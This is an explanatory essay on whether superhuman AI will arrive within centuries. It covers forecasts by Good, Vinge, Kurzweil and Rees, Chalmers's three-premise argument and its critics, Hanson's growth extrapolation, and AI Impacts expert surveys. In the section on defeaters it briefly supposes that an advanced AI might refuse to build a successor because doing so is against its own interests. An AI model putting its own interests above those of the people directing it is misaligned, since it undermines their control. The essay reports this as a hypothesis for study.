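# Will superhuman machine intellects emerge within centuries? Long-range forecasts and the innovation they assume

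## What is being forecast, and what does "within centuries" add?

Since the 1960s, a number of scientists and philosophers have predicted that people will build machines that think far better than people do. The best-known predictions give a specific year. Other forecasters expect the same machines but do not claim they will arrive by 2045, or even by 2100. They say "within centuries", usually on the condition that innovation continues in computing, biotechnology and nanotechnology.

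### The terms

A *machine intellect* is an artificial system judged by the mental work it can do, whether or not it has a robot body. *Human-level AI* is at least as capable as a typical human across the range of mental tasks, so a program that beats every grandmaster at chess but can do nothing else does not qualify. *Superintelligence* is a machine intellect far beyond the most capable human in nearly all mental tasks.

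The idea of superintelligence goes back, more or less, to the statistician Irving John Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) tried to work out how such a machine might be organised, and guessed that it would contain vast artificial neural circuitry. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, the machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion".

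*Singularity* is a later and more popular word for that runaway. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge established this sense in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), a paper for a NASA symposium. He meant the point at which greater-than-human intelligence takes over the driving of progress and our existing models of the future stop working. Others use the word more loosely. The inventor Ray Kurzweil applies it to a period of extremely fast technological change in which humans merge with their machines. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said in July 2026 that we are now in the singularity, but he described one long exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which is hard to reconcile with the rupture Vinge described. A forecast that spans centuries doesn't require a runaway or a singularity. It could still come true if human engineers improved their machines a little every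 year for two hundred years and no machine ever redesigned itself.

(Speed makes the definition of superintelligence a bit slippery. Vinge separated "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from "strong superhumanity", a mind of a better kind. Run a dog's mind for a thousand subjective years, he suggested, and it is doubtful that you get a single human insight. But a human-level mind running a million times faster than ours would live through a year in about half a minute, and most people would call that superhuman for practical purposes.)

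### Possible, coming, and coming by a date

People who argue about superhuman machines are often arguing about different claims:

1. Such machines are possible. Nothing in physics, or in the nature of thought, rules them out.
2. Such machines will arrive. Somebody will actually build one.
3. Such machines will arrive by some stated date.

Each claim on this list assumes the ones before it, but someone can accept an early claim and reject the later ones. The physicist Roger Penrose and the philosopher John Searle argued against the possibility of machine minds. If they are right, there is no arrival date to forecast, and Vinge took their arguments as one reason the singularity might never happen.

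Showing that superhuman machines will arrive, and not just that they are possible, takes an argument about what people will do. Vinge argued that every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so a government that forbids the work ensures that somebody else gets there first. He concluded that if the singularity can happen, it will. This is a decent argument that people will have a motive to build such machines, but it doesn't address how long the work takes, and it assumes that civilisation stays in good enough shape to do it.

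Forecasting a date also requires knowing how hard the problem is and how fast people are making progress on it, and even the difficulty is very uncertain. Vinge described a workshop that the supercomputer firm Thinking Machines Corporation held in August 1992. The participants mostly agreed that minds could exist on non-biological hardware, but they disagreed about how much hardware would match a brain. A minority thought the largest computers of the day were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain. The majority accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that hardware parity was ten to forty years away. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most researchers believed, which might put computers short of the brain by a factor of as much as ten billion.

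The estimates of those two minorities differ by a factor of ten million, or about 23 doublings. At one doubling every two years, the usual statement of Moore's law (the long-running trend in the number of transistors on a chip), that gap takes about 46 years to close. One open question about neurons could therefore move the date of hardware parity by nearly half a century. A shift that large would invalidate a forecast that named a decade but would barely affect one that said "within centuries".

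A *century-scale forecast* is a forecast that superintelligence will arrive within roughly one to three hundred years, with no claim about particular decades. It is stronger than a bare "will arrive", which would allow a wait of ten thousand years, and weaker than "by 2045". It is consistent with the dated forecasts, since anyone who expects superintelligence by 2045 also expects it within centuries. The two sides disagree only when the century-scale forecaster thinks the evidence doesn't support the named year.

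A longer deadline helps the forecast only if progress continues throughout that time. Vinge thought that if the pessimists about neurons were right, there might be no singularity, because engineers would fail to automate the increasingly complex design work that the hardware trend required, and the trend would flatten out too early.

### The forecasts with dates

Good thought it "more probable than not" that somebody would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. In 1993, Vinge expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years. The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for thirty years, so Vinge was more specific and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out the case for expecting superhuman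 AI within the first third of the twenty-first century.

Kurzweil's dates are the most famous. In *Reinventing humanity*, Kurzweil (2006) forecast "strong AI", his term for machine thinking that exceeds the human kind, for 2029, and machine intelligence vastly exceeding biological intelligence by the mid-2040s. Interviewed on the radio programme Science Friday about his 2024 book, he kept 2029 for a machine that passes the Turing test (holding a conversation that a judge can't tell from a human's), though he said it would probably come sooner, and kept 2045 for the singularity.

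These forecasters were not all dating the same event. Good's date was for a machine that outclasses everyone at every intellectual activity. Vinge's was for superhuman intelligence by any of four routes: a superhuman computer, a large network that "wakes up" together with its users, people closely coupled to computers, or people with biologically improved brains. The last two routes enhance people rather than produce a separate machine intellect. Kurzweil's 2045, as TIME described it, is when humans merge with AI through brain-to-computer interfaces and become much smarter. That merger could happen without any separate machine intellect surpassing humans, or fail to happen even if many such intellects existed. So "will the singularity come by 2045?" is partly a different question from "will superintelligence come within centuries?", not just a more precise version of it.

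The best part of Muehlhauser (2012), a short survey chapter, is a similar split between the claim that human-level AI will arrive before 2100 and the dependent claim that vastly superhuman AI will follow through an intelligence explosion. Someone can accept the first, doubt the explosion, and still expect superintelligence eventually by slower means. Muehlhauser also warns against detailed stories about the future, because a chain of individually probable steps can be improbable as a whole. Forecasts that give dates tend to be chains of this kind.

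An anecdote in Kurzweil's *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001) suggests that forecasters who give dates and those who speak of centuries sometimes disagree only about the rate of progress. A Nobel laureate on a panel had dismissed the idea of self-replicating nanoscale machines, saying that nobody would see them for a hundred years. Kurzweil agreed that a hundred years was a reasonable estimate of the work involved, at the rate of progress at the time. But he held that the rate doubles every decade, so a century's worth of progress would take 25 calendar years. Plain doubling gives about 30 years, but Kurzweil also believed that the acceleration itself speeds up, which his figure requires.

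### Rees and the cautious view

The British astronomer Martin Rees, a former president of the Royal Society, gives the clearest short statement of the century-scale position. In *Organic Intelligence Has No Long-Term Future*, Rees (2015) held that people who disagree about advanced AI disagree about how fast it will develop, not about its direction. He wrote that few doubt machines will surpass more and more distinctively human capabilities, or enhance them through cyborg technology. Some people expect this within decades, while "the cautious amongst us" think in centuries.

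He is confident about the direction for physical reasons. Chemistry and metabolism limit the size and processing power of "wet" brains, and human brains may already be close to those limits. Silicon computers don't have the same limits. If brains stay the same while computers keep improving, computers should eventually overtake them, and this conclusion doesn't depend on knowing when.

Rees offered no calculation that yields "centuries", and "few doubt" is his impression of opinion, not a poll result. Penrose and Searle, for example, doubted it. In the essay, "centuries" is the slow end of his range, and he remarked that even this is an instant compared with the Darwinian selection that produced humanity, and less than a millionth of the time that lies ahead. *Some Thoughts on 2050 and Beyond* (Rees, 2019) makes the same comparison about redesigning human beings. Rees thought that genetic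 and cyborg technology could do it in "only centuries", while natural selection would need thousands of centuries. Centuries are short to a cosmologist, so whether the machines come in 2045 or 2245 hardly matters to his argument, though it matters a great deal to anyone making plans.

Rees (2015), in *How soon will robots take over the world?*, called scientists "rotten forecasters" and denied that anyone can predict the path of technology several decades ahead. That is in slight tension with a claim about the next few centuries, but I don't think it contradicts the claim if the claim is about where technology ends up and not how it gets there.

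The weak point is the assumption that progress will continue. Even if forecasters agree that machines are becoming more capable, that trend guarantees superhuman intellects only if it continues, and it could stop. This is why century-scale forecasts are so often conditional on continued innovation, and why the philosopher David Chalmers, who gave the general argument its most careful form, allowed for disasters and deliberate prevention.

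### Why three fields

Computing is the direct route, since a machine intellect is a computer running the right software. Three of Vinge's four routes depend largely on better hardware, and he based his date mainly on the steady improvement in hardware. But he thought the software would also be needed and would probably take many false starts, so machines might become self-aware only well after their hardware had overtaken the brain.

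Biotechnology is relevant for two reasons. First, it could help researchers learn from the brain as a working example. Good thought that designing an ultraintelligent machine would require more understanding of the human brain, or human thought, or both. Better tools for mapping brains could supply that understanding, and in the extreme case could permit *whole brain emulation*, which means running a scanned brain's processes on a computer closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, biologically enhanced people, though not machine intellects themselves, might be better at building them. Kurzweil expected little competition to machines from enhanced brains. He put a human brain at about 10^16 calculations per second, and all human brains together at about 10^26, and thought bioengineering would not appreciably change either number.

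Kurzweil expected nanotechnology, engineering at the scale of billionths of a metre, to provide the computing power for strong AI and microscopic robots that would scan living brains in great detail. He acknowledged that the word covers two different things. In the broad sense, it includes electronics with features smaller than 100 nanometres, which already existed by 2006. But he was waiting for structures that can assemble other structures like themselves. This is close to *atomically precise manufacturing*, in which products are built by placing atoms or molecules exactly. Progress in nanotechnology in the broad sense does not necessarily bring such structures closer.

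He also thought that nanotechnology might make strong AI possible, or that strong AI might solve the design problems that hold nanotechnology back. He guessed that nanotechnology would come first, around 2025, and strong AI four years later. But if strong AI could come first, full nanotechnology isn't strictly necessary for machine intellects. Biological enhancement isn't necessary either, if someone can write the software without it. Of the three fields, only computing is necessary for every route to a machine intellect.

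These fields have been grouped together for different purposes. In 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, presented genetics, nanotechnology and robotics together as dangers in his *Wired* essay "Why the future doesn't need us". The Register (2000) summarised his main concern as destructive self-replication arising from the three, and already used the abbreviation GNR. Two years later a report for the US government, *Converging Technologies for Improving Human Performance* (Bainbridge and Roco, 2002), grouped a slightly different set of fields as ways to make people more capable. It combined nanotechnology, biotechnology, information technology and cognitive science. Kurzweil then took up genetics, nanotechnology and robotics as the "three overlapping revolutions" that would bring about the singularity. The familiarity of the grouping is no evidence that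 superintelligence needs all of these fields.

### What "robotic" means

Kurzweil's list includes robotics, but he explained that by "robotic" he meant artificial intelligence in all its variations, not primarily humanoid machines that take up physical space.

Outthinking people and doing all their physical work are different milestones, and either could come long before the other. Good's definition covers only intellectual activities, so a machine without limbs could satisfy it. Physical work also requires sensing, grip, balance and the ability to cope with irregular, cluttered buildings. Rees observed in 2019 that machines were still clumsy compared with children in sensing and handling the real world. He listed plumbing and gardening among the hardest jobs to automate, while legal work, accountancy and computer coding seemed more exposed. A superintelligence might well design good robots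 quickly, but they would still have to be manufactured, so plumbers could remain in work for some time after machines surpassed the best human mathematicians.

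## What is the argument that superintelligence will come within centuries?

Rees gave no calculation behind "centuries", but Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, argued for the claim from separate premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. In *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), he answered 26 commentaries by philosophers, AI researchers and others. By his count, about fifteen were sympathetic to the idea of an intelligence explosion and about ten were sceptical to some degree, though only three of the most sceptical engaged with his premises in detail.

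### Three premises and their deadlines

Chalmers uses "AI" to mean an artificial system at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", his term for superintelligence, is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that person is beyond a mouse. The argument runs:

1. *Equivalence.* People will create AI before long.
2. *Extension.* If there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after.
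3. *Amplification.* If there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after.

It follows that there will be AI++ before too long. Chalmers qualified every line of the argument with "absent defeaters". A *defeater* is anything that keeps intelligent beings from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research.

He stipulated that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" is the sum of one "before long" and two "soon after"s, which he also treated as within centuries, allowing an extra century or so.

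Chalmers preferred centuries because he distrusted the methods behind the earlier dates. Eliezer Yudkowsky, for example, had extrapolated hardware trends in 1996 to predict a singularity by 2021. But Chalmers thought the main bottleneck was software, and in 2010 he believed that nobody had come close to finding the right algorithms. Kurzweil's date depended on when engineers could emulate a whole brain, and Chalmers had the impression that most neuroscientists found such dates too optimistic. Allowing centuries made his prediction conservative but kept it close enough to the present to be interesting.

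His own forecast was shorter than that. He said he would be surprised by human-level AI within three decades, or before about 2040, but he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one-half. So "centuries" was the deadline he thought he could defend, not his best guess at the date.

How confident anyone should be in the forecast depends heavily on how likely defeaters are. Suppose someone gives the first premise a 90% chance of being true, and each later premise a 90% chance if the earlier ones are true. The conclusion that superintelligence will arrive, absent defeaters, then has about a 73% chance. If that person also sees a 20% chance that a defeater intervenes, the chance that superintelligence arrives falls to about 58%. These numbers are only an illustration, and Chalmers offered none of his own for AI++.

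### Copying a brain, or repeating evolution

Chalmers supports the equivalence premise mainly by appealing to whole brain emulation. He argues that the brain is a machine, in that its parts behave and interact according to laws, and that people will be able to emulate this machine before long. An emulation that behaves roughly as a brain does would count as AI, so there will be AI before long unless defeaters prevent it.

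The claim that people will have this capacity "before long" combines a point about physics with a point about scientific progress. Chalmers held that a computer can in principle simulate microphysical processes as closely as one likes, which would make emulation possible but doesn't show when it will happen. He based the timing on the general advance of science, since researchers keep getting better at understanding and simulating biological machines and he saw no limit to this.

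The cultural theorist Arkady Plotnitsky objected that brains may be too complex for anyone to emulate in the time allowed. Chalmers's reply was the closest he came to deriving his estimate of "centuries". He thought it more than likely that by 2100 people would be able to simulate individual cells, their connections and the way those connections change with experience. He allowed another century for any other structure, inside neurons or in the overall architecture, that mattered to intelligent behaviour, and a third for the body and its surroundings, which gives a date of about 2300. He called these "seat-of-the-pants estimates" rather than science, which is fair, but slow progress on simulating cells this century would still count against them.

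Chalmers's other argument is that evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to do it much faster. But evolution may have been lucky. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom pointed out that intelligent observers will always find themselves on a planet where intelligence evolved, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion. We can therefore infer little from our existence about how hard it was for intelligence to evolve.

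There are partial answers to this. Octopuses evolved a fair degree of intelligence separately from our lineage, which is harder to attribute to the selection effect. Also, under a disputed principle of probability called the self-indication assumption, the fact that you exist favours hypotheses with many observers, and so favours the view that intelligence evolves easily. Chalmers had some sympathy with the principle, but concluded that the worries were serious enough to give evolution a secondary role and rest the equivalence premise mainly on emulation.

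### Could human-level AI be impossible?

Some critics deny that any amount of time would be enough. Awret (2012), in his *Introduction* to the commentaries, placed the neuroscientist Susan Greenfield in this group because she argued that the brain is not a computational system. Penrose similarly holds that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. But Chalmers's argument does not require the AI to be an ordinary computer. If brains use some unusual physical process, engineers could in principle build a device that uses it too.

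Searle's objection is that a system could copy all of a person's behaviour and still understand nothing. Chalmers disagreed, but for this argument he defined intelligence by behaviour. A machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The remaining objection is that something nonphysical in the mind drives behaviour and that nobody could build a substitute for it. Chalmers has some sympathy with dualism about consciousness but saw little evidence for this stronger claim. He didn't consider the matter entirely settled.

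The philosopher Selmer Bringsjord used the theory of computation to argue that ordinary AI could never lead to AI++. A Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, cannot by itself create a machine that computes more than any Turing machine can. Chalmers replied that this argument confuses intelligence with computational class. Mice, apes, ordinary people and Einstein may all fall within what Turing machines can do, and Bringsjord gave no reason to think that Einstein was near the upper limit of that range.

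Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith, whom Thorstad (2024) lists among the doubters of human-level AI in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, raise a version of the complexity worry that more time would not resolve. They hold that the brain is a complex system that nobody can model mathematically well enough to run the model on a computer. This would be a serious problem for anyone who wanted to predict exactly what a particular brain will do, but Chalmers's emulation only has to reproduce approximate patterns of behaviour. To rule out human-level AI altogether, the objection must also cover learning systems, whose designers never write down equations for a brain.

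Iris van Rooij and colleagues (2024) aim directly at learning systems, in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who has perfect data and can use any machine-learning method, including methods that nobody has invented yet. Her task is to find an algorithm *A*, no longer than some fixed length, that behaves in a human-like way slightly more often than chance:

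Pr[*A*(*s*) ∈ *B*ₛ] ≥ |*B*ₛ| / |*B*| + ε(*n*)

Here *s* is a situation drawn at random from a distribution *D*, *B* is the set of all possible behaviours, and *B*ₛ is the set of those suitable in *s*. The fraction is the success rate of random guessing. The margin ε(*n*) can be small, but it can't shrink faster than some power of *n*, the size of the situations. She needs only a non-negligible chance of finding such an algorithm. Van Rooij and colleagues prove that her problem is NP-hard, so it is at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows a fast general method. They describe human-like AI as possible in principle but "provably infeasible".

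Critics of the proof have objected to what it assumes about *D*. The theorem concerns a learner who has to cope with any distribution, including ones with no helpful pattern. Human behaviour is one particular, highly structured distribution, and the proof doesn't establish that it is among the hard ones. To repair this, someone would have to define "human-like" precisely and account for the built-in tendency of particular learning systems to favour some patterns over others. This gap seems decisive for now, since plenty of problems are NP-hard in general but manageable in the cases people care about, such as planning delivery routes. The theorem is also about learning from samples of behaviour, so it doesn't apply to an engineer who copies a working brain.

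Greenfield, the cyberneticist Francis Heylighen and the psychiatrist Chris Nunn raised a different worry, that AI will lack understanding, a body or a culture. Chalmers answered that if intelligence depends on these things, engineers can supply them, for example by giving the AI a robotic body and the company of other intelligent systems. This might take longer, which is another reason to allow centuries.

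### From human level to far beyond it

Chalmers based the extension premise on the idea of an *extendible method*, one that people can easily improve so that it yields more intelligent systems. Biological reproduction, the standard way of making human-level intelligence, doesn't qualify because, as he observed, better sex doesn't produce more intelligent babies. But programmers nearly always find ways to improve a program, and he expected that people could improve learning algorithms and artificial evolution too.

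Brain emulation is the route that best supports the equivalence premise, but it does the least for the extension premise, because a more faithful copy of a brain is no more intelligent than the original. Running the copy faster doesn't directly help either, because Chalmers doesn't count extra speed alone as extra intelligence. He expected emulations to help indirectly, since researchers could modify them, study them to learn how thinking works, or set large numbers of fast ones to work on designing something better.

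The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method can be extended without limit. Chalmers replied that a small extension is enough to get from AI to AI+. A critic would have to say that the limit falls almost exactly at the human level, and it would be a strange coincidence if evolution had stopped just there. In *Is Superintelligence Impossible?*, a discussion with Dennett, Chalmers said that all the human minds so far occupy "just the tiniest corner" of the range of possible minds.

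The amplification premise is more doubtful. Let AI₁ be the first AI+, AI₀ its creator, and δ the difference in intelligence between them. If every system in the sequence designs a successor at least δ more intelligent than itself, then AIₙ is at least *n*δ above AI₀, and with enough generations the sequence reaches AI++.

Chalmers also allowed δ to be a ratio. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, and superintelligence means a hundred times human intelligence, reaching it takes 49 generations. At two years per generation, that is about a century, even without an intelligence explosion. Chalmers's own forecast of "within decades" requires shorter generations, which he expected because AI+ would run on much faster hardware than a brain.

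But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the sequence keeps rising forever without getting more than about 21% above its starting point. To rule this out, Chalmers needs what he calls the *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

In support, Chalmers compared Alan Turing with an average human. The difference between them is small on a scale that includes mice, but it allowed Turing to design a computer when the average human designed nothing of importance. Chalmers also described a parody that a teacher put to him after a talk. If we could train a "superteacher" better than any existing teacher, it could train a better one still, and a teaching explosion would follow. Hardly anyone would expect that, because a teacher who is 10% better does not reliably produce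 pupils who teach 10% better. Chalmers thought AI design might differ from teaching in this respect. He was mildly disappointed that no commentator had examined the proportionality thesis, since he thought his argument might depend largely on it.

Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, objected that the Turing example shows growth at a single moment, the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries were still available. The example also treats intelligence and design ability as the same thing. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was, but they didn't design computers.

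He gave several reasons to expect returns to fall. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, and a later section covers how far research productivity has fallen. Bottlenecks also limit progress. If programmers speed up nine-tenths of an algorithm without limit but can't speed up the rest, the whole runs only ten times faster. Energy, capital and the size of atoms set further limits. In chess, Go, weather prediction and protein folding, exponential increases in computing power have brought at best linear gains in performance. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million-fold between 1972 and 2022, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent.

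These are good reasons to doubt a sudden explosion, but weaker reasons to doubt superintelligence within centuries, which was not Thorstad's main target. He was willing to grant, for the sake of argument, that machines may approach human intelligence. To show how far ordinary exponential growth falls short of an explosion, he calculated that intelligence growing at 2% a year would take almost 350 years to increase a thousandfold. The same calculation is almost encouraging for a forecast that spans centuries, since a hundredfold increase at that rate would take about 233 years.

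Still, 2% a year for two centuries is sustained exponential growth, and diminishing returns would slow it unless research effort grew to compensate. Effort could grow, because AI systems that do research can be run in ever larger numbers. The main question is whether effort would grow faster than the difficulty of the research. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?*, a philosophical assessment of these criticisms, treats the most extreme takeoffs as highly improbable but rapid self-improvement with consequences for safety as credible.

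The argument so far treats intelligence as one measurable quantity, which some philosophers, including Jesse Prinz, doubt it is. Even if they are wrong, the choice of scale matters, because equal steps on one scale can become shrinking steps on a logarithmic one. Chalmers therefore limited the argument to measures that fit our ordinary judgements. Daniel Dennett objected that any measure humans devise will be centred on humans. Chalmers answered that such a measure would at least capture something humans care about.

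Chalmers also restated the argument without relying on the concept of intelligence. Let *G* be a capacity, such as programming ability, where more of it brings at least proportionately more ability to create systems that have it. Let *H* be another capacity we care about, such as a particular kind of reasoning, which rises at least slowly as *G* rises. If people can create a system with more *G* than they have themselves, then absent defeaters *G* will explode and *H* will rise with it. This version avoids the objection about measuring intelligence, but it raises the question of which capacities are correlated. A machine could become far better at programming without becoming much better at making peace. Chalmers suspected that enough capacities would rise together to make the result interesting, but he acknowledged that how closely they are correlated is an open question.

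### Hanson's extrapolation

The economist Robin Hanson agreed that vastly greater mental capacities will probably arrive within centuries, but he thought Chalmers's argument was unnecessarily complicated. Hanson simply extrapolated from past economic growth.

Over roughly a million years, the number of human foragers rose from ten thousand to ten million, doubling about every 100,000 years. From about 5,000 to 300 years ago, the farming population doubled about every 1,000 years. Over the last century, the world economy has doubled about every 15 years. The farming population grew around 100 times as fast as the foraging population, and the industrial economy grew around 67 times as fast as the farming population. Another jump of that size would cut the world economy's doubling time to two or three months.

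Hanson estimated the timing by comparing the number of doublings in each era. By his round figures, foraging had about ten, farming had about five, and the last century of industry alone has had nearly seven. He judged that the industrial era as a whole had already had more doublings than either of the earlier eras. If eras last for a similar number of doublings, a new one should start within a century or so, if one is coming at all.

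Hanson infers a lot from two transitions. He has to assume that there will be a third, that it will be about as large as the others, and that counting doublings is a sensible way to date it. The series also switches from population to economic output partway through. He acknowledged that trends need not continue and that some capacities may have fundamental limits. World population shows the risk of extrapolating. Thorstad recalls that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbolic curve to it in 1960 and got an infinite population by 2026, whereas the United Nations projection Thorstad cites levels off at around 11 billion by 2100.

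Chalmers replied that Hanson had neglected the deadline of centuries. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade (the Flynn effect), but three centuries at that rate would add only 90 points, enough to reach AI+ at best. Cultural and economic development may be more powerful, but by Hanson's own account it took about 100,000 years to raise humanity's collective abilities by as much as Chalmers's definition requires. Chalmers saw no argument that the same gain could be made in a few centuries.

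Hanson's figures do suggest an argument. Population and output have doubled perhaps fifteen times in the last 100,000 years, with about six doublings before industry, a few in the next two centuries, and nearly seven in the past century. At the current rate, they would double twenty more times in the next three hundred years, without a new era of growth. But a world with a million times as much output need not be much better at thinking. Hanson's conclusion also doesn't require any single superhuman machine, because he counts the abilities of a whole civilisation as intelligence. He did expect machines to improve faster than biology, but he was less confident of this, and only this expectation supports a forecast about machine intellects.

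In *When Is "Soon"?*, Hanson questioned whether the number of years matters much. If the next 300 years hold as much change as the last 100,000, but everything speeds up together, each generation might relate to the next roughly as generations always have. He thought Chalmers's worries about humans losing control made sense only if one machine suddenly pulled far ahead of everyone else.

### Defeaters and continued innovation

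Chalmers sorted defeaters into *situational* ones, such as disasters and resource shortages, and *motivational* ones, where people or machines choose not to build a more intelligent successor or actively prevent others from doing so. He thought motivational defeaters were the most likely, but was far from sure that there would be any. When he raised the idea of prevention with cadets and staff at West Point, the consensus was that the United States government would not try it because, much as Vinge had argued, a rival would build such machines first. Machines might also refuse to build a successor, since an AI+ could work out that doing so was against its own interests.

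Chalmers also responded to Prinz's argument that a defeater is practically certain. According to Bostrom's simulation argument, if superintelligence is likely, superintelligent beings have probably run enormous numbers of simulated worlds, and we probably live in one. Prinz built on this, arguing that our creators would destroy us before we became intelligent enough to threaten them. Chalmers answered that most simulations would probably run unobserved, perhaps by the million overnight, to collect statistics. Their creators might well be able to seal them off and would have little to fear from what happened inside. Prinz also suggested that disease, environmental destruction or weapons could wipe us out first, which is easier to take seriously. Chalmers didn't dispute this, since his conclusion applies only if there are no defeaters.

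A slowdown in innovation alone is harder to classify. Some of Chalmers's claims don't depend on innovation. The brain would still be a machine, and minds better than ours would still be possible, even if everybody stopped inventing things. But somebody has to develop the means to emulate a brain or find algorithms that make emulation unnecessary. The extension premise requires much less, only further improvements to a method that already works. The amplification premise requires many more rounds of invention, although machines would be doing the inventing by then. Hanson's extrapolation avoids the proportionality thesis, but it depends on economy-wide innovation throughout.

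The equivalence premise is false if researchers never find a workable method because the problem is too hard, since they then never had the capacity to build AI. The premise can still be true if a war destroys the laboratories first, because a war is a defeater. Chalmers admitted that the line between these cases is blurry and that a shortage of resources might fall on either side. If the work is possible but so expensive that nobody pays for it for three hundred years, Chalmers could classify that as a defeater and keep his conclusion, but anyone who had predicted superintelligence by 2300 would still have been wrong.

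## What dates have experts given, and how much weight falls after 2100?

Chalmers put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at over half. Researchers surveyed since then mostly agree, and few say it will take centuries. But as a group they usually place about a fifth of the probability after 2100, and in the best-known survey a change of wording raised that share to more than half.

### The AI Impacts surveys

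AI Impacts, a research group in Berkeley, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, a 2025 journal article by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey, which was sent to people who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022. AI Impacts offered a $50 reward and received 2,778 replies from 18,459 working email addresses, a response rate of 15% (*2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, AI Impacts, 2023).

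Some respondents were asked about *high-level machine intelligence* (HLMI), which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They were told to ignore tasks where being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to think about what is feasible, not what people will adopt. They were also told to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption", so the HLMI dates are conditional in much the same way as the century-scale forecasts.

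Other respondents were asked about *full automation of labour* (FAOL), the point at which machines could be built to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. The HLMI question received 1,714 answers and the FAOL question received 774.

Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for the chance of reaching the milestone to be 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average reached 50% in 2047 for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and in 2116 for full automation of labor (FAOL).

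AI Impacts ran the fourth survey in December 2024 but published it only in September 2026. Respondents again gave earlier dates than in the previous survey. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian business news site Portfolio, about 10% of 19,874 invitations received a reply, and 1,580 people remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

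| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The HLMI date barely moved in the six years to 2022, then moved 18 years earlier in about two years. The FAOL date first moved 28 years later, then 66 years earlier. Respondents had good reason to update, since ChatGPT came out between the second and third surveys. But forecasts that can change by decades within two years may change again.

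It's hard to say which way the choice of respondents biases these dates. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that such surveys may attract researchers who are optimistic about their field. But Portfolio reports that the fourth survey probably underrepresents staff at the leading AI companies, because those companies now publish less at the venues AI Impacts draws on. Grace and colleagues checked whether people with unusual views were more likely to reply, and found nothing that would change the results much. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive. This is some evidence that enthusiasts didn't dominate the sample, but it also means that most of these experts had not thought much about the question.

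### Two questions, 69 years apart

The 2023 respondents put full automation of labor (FAOL) 69 years later than high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), and Grace and colleagues say they don't know why. The gap is surprising because HLMI should bring full automation, or very nearly. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left.

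The condition about science can't account for most of the gap. Only the HLMI respondents had to assume that research would go on undisturbed, so the others might have been allowing for wars and other catastrophes. But Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, read further points off the averaged curves from the 2023 data, and the chance of FAOL reaches only 20% by 2051, when the chance of HLMI is already above 50%. The condition alone would explain that only if respondents thought a disaster serious enough to block automation had about a 60% chance of happening by the middle of the century, and it seems very unlikely that they did.

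The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for FAOL, respondents estimated when truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated, and estimate a date for that too. Someone who has just given 2150 for the hardest job they can think of is very unlikely to give 2050 for all jobs. The HLMI respondents had no such prompt, and "every task" may well have made them think of typical tasks. This is still a guess, because nobody has confirmed it by varying the order.

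Forecasts also depend heavily on whether respondents are asked for years or for probabilities. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance of HLMI was 17 years away when they had to name the year, but 34 years away when they had to give probabilities for set years.

People with settled views about the date would have given similar answers to all these questions. Adamczewski says a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, which seems about right. He also found that other authors who repeat a date mostly choose the earlier one, for HLMI. Of the 20 works he checked that cite the 2023 survey, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and 13 gave neither.

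Both definitions also cover physical work, which a machine intellect need not be able to do. Respondents who expected the last occupation to be automated to be a manual one were partly forecasting robotics, so the FAOL date probably overstates how long they expect to wait for a machine intellect.

### How much falls after 2100?

On the averaged curves from 2023, the probability of HLMI reaches 80% in 2110, so a little over a fifth of the probability lies after 2100. For FAOL, more than half lies after 2100, and the curve doesn't reach 80% until 2843.

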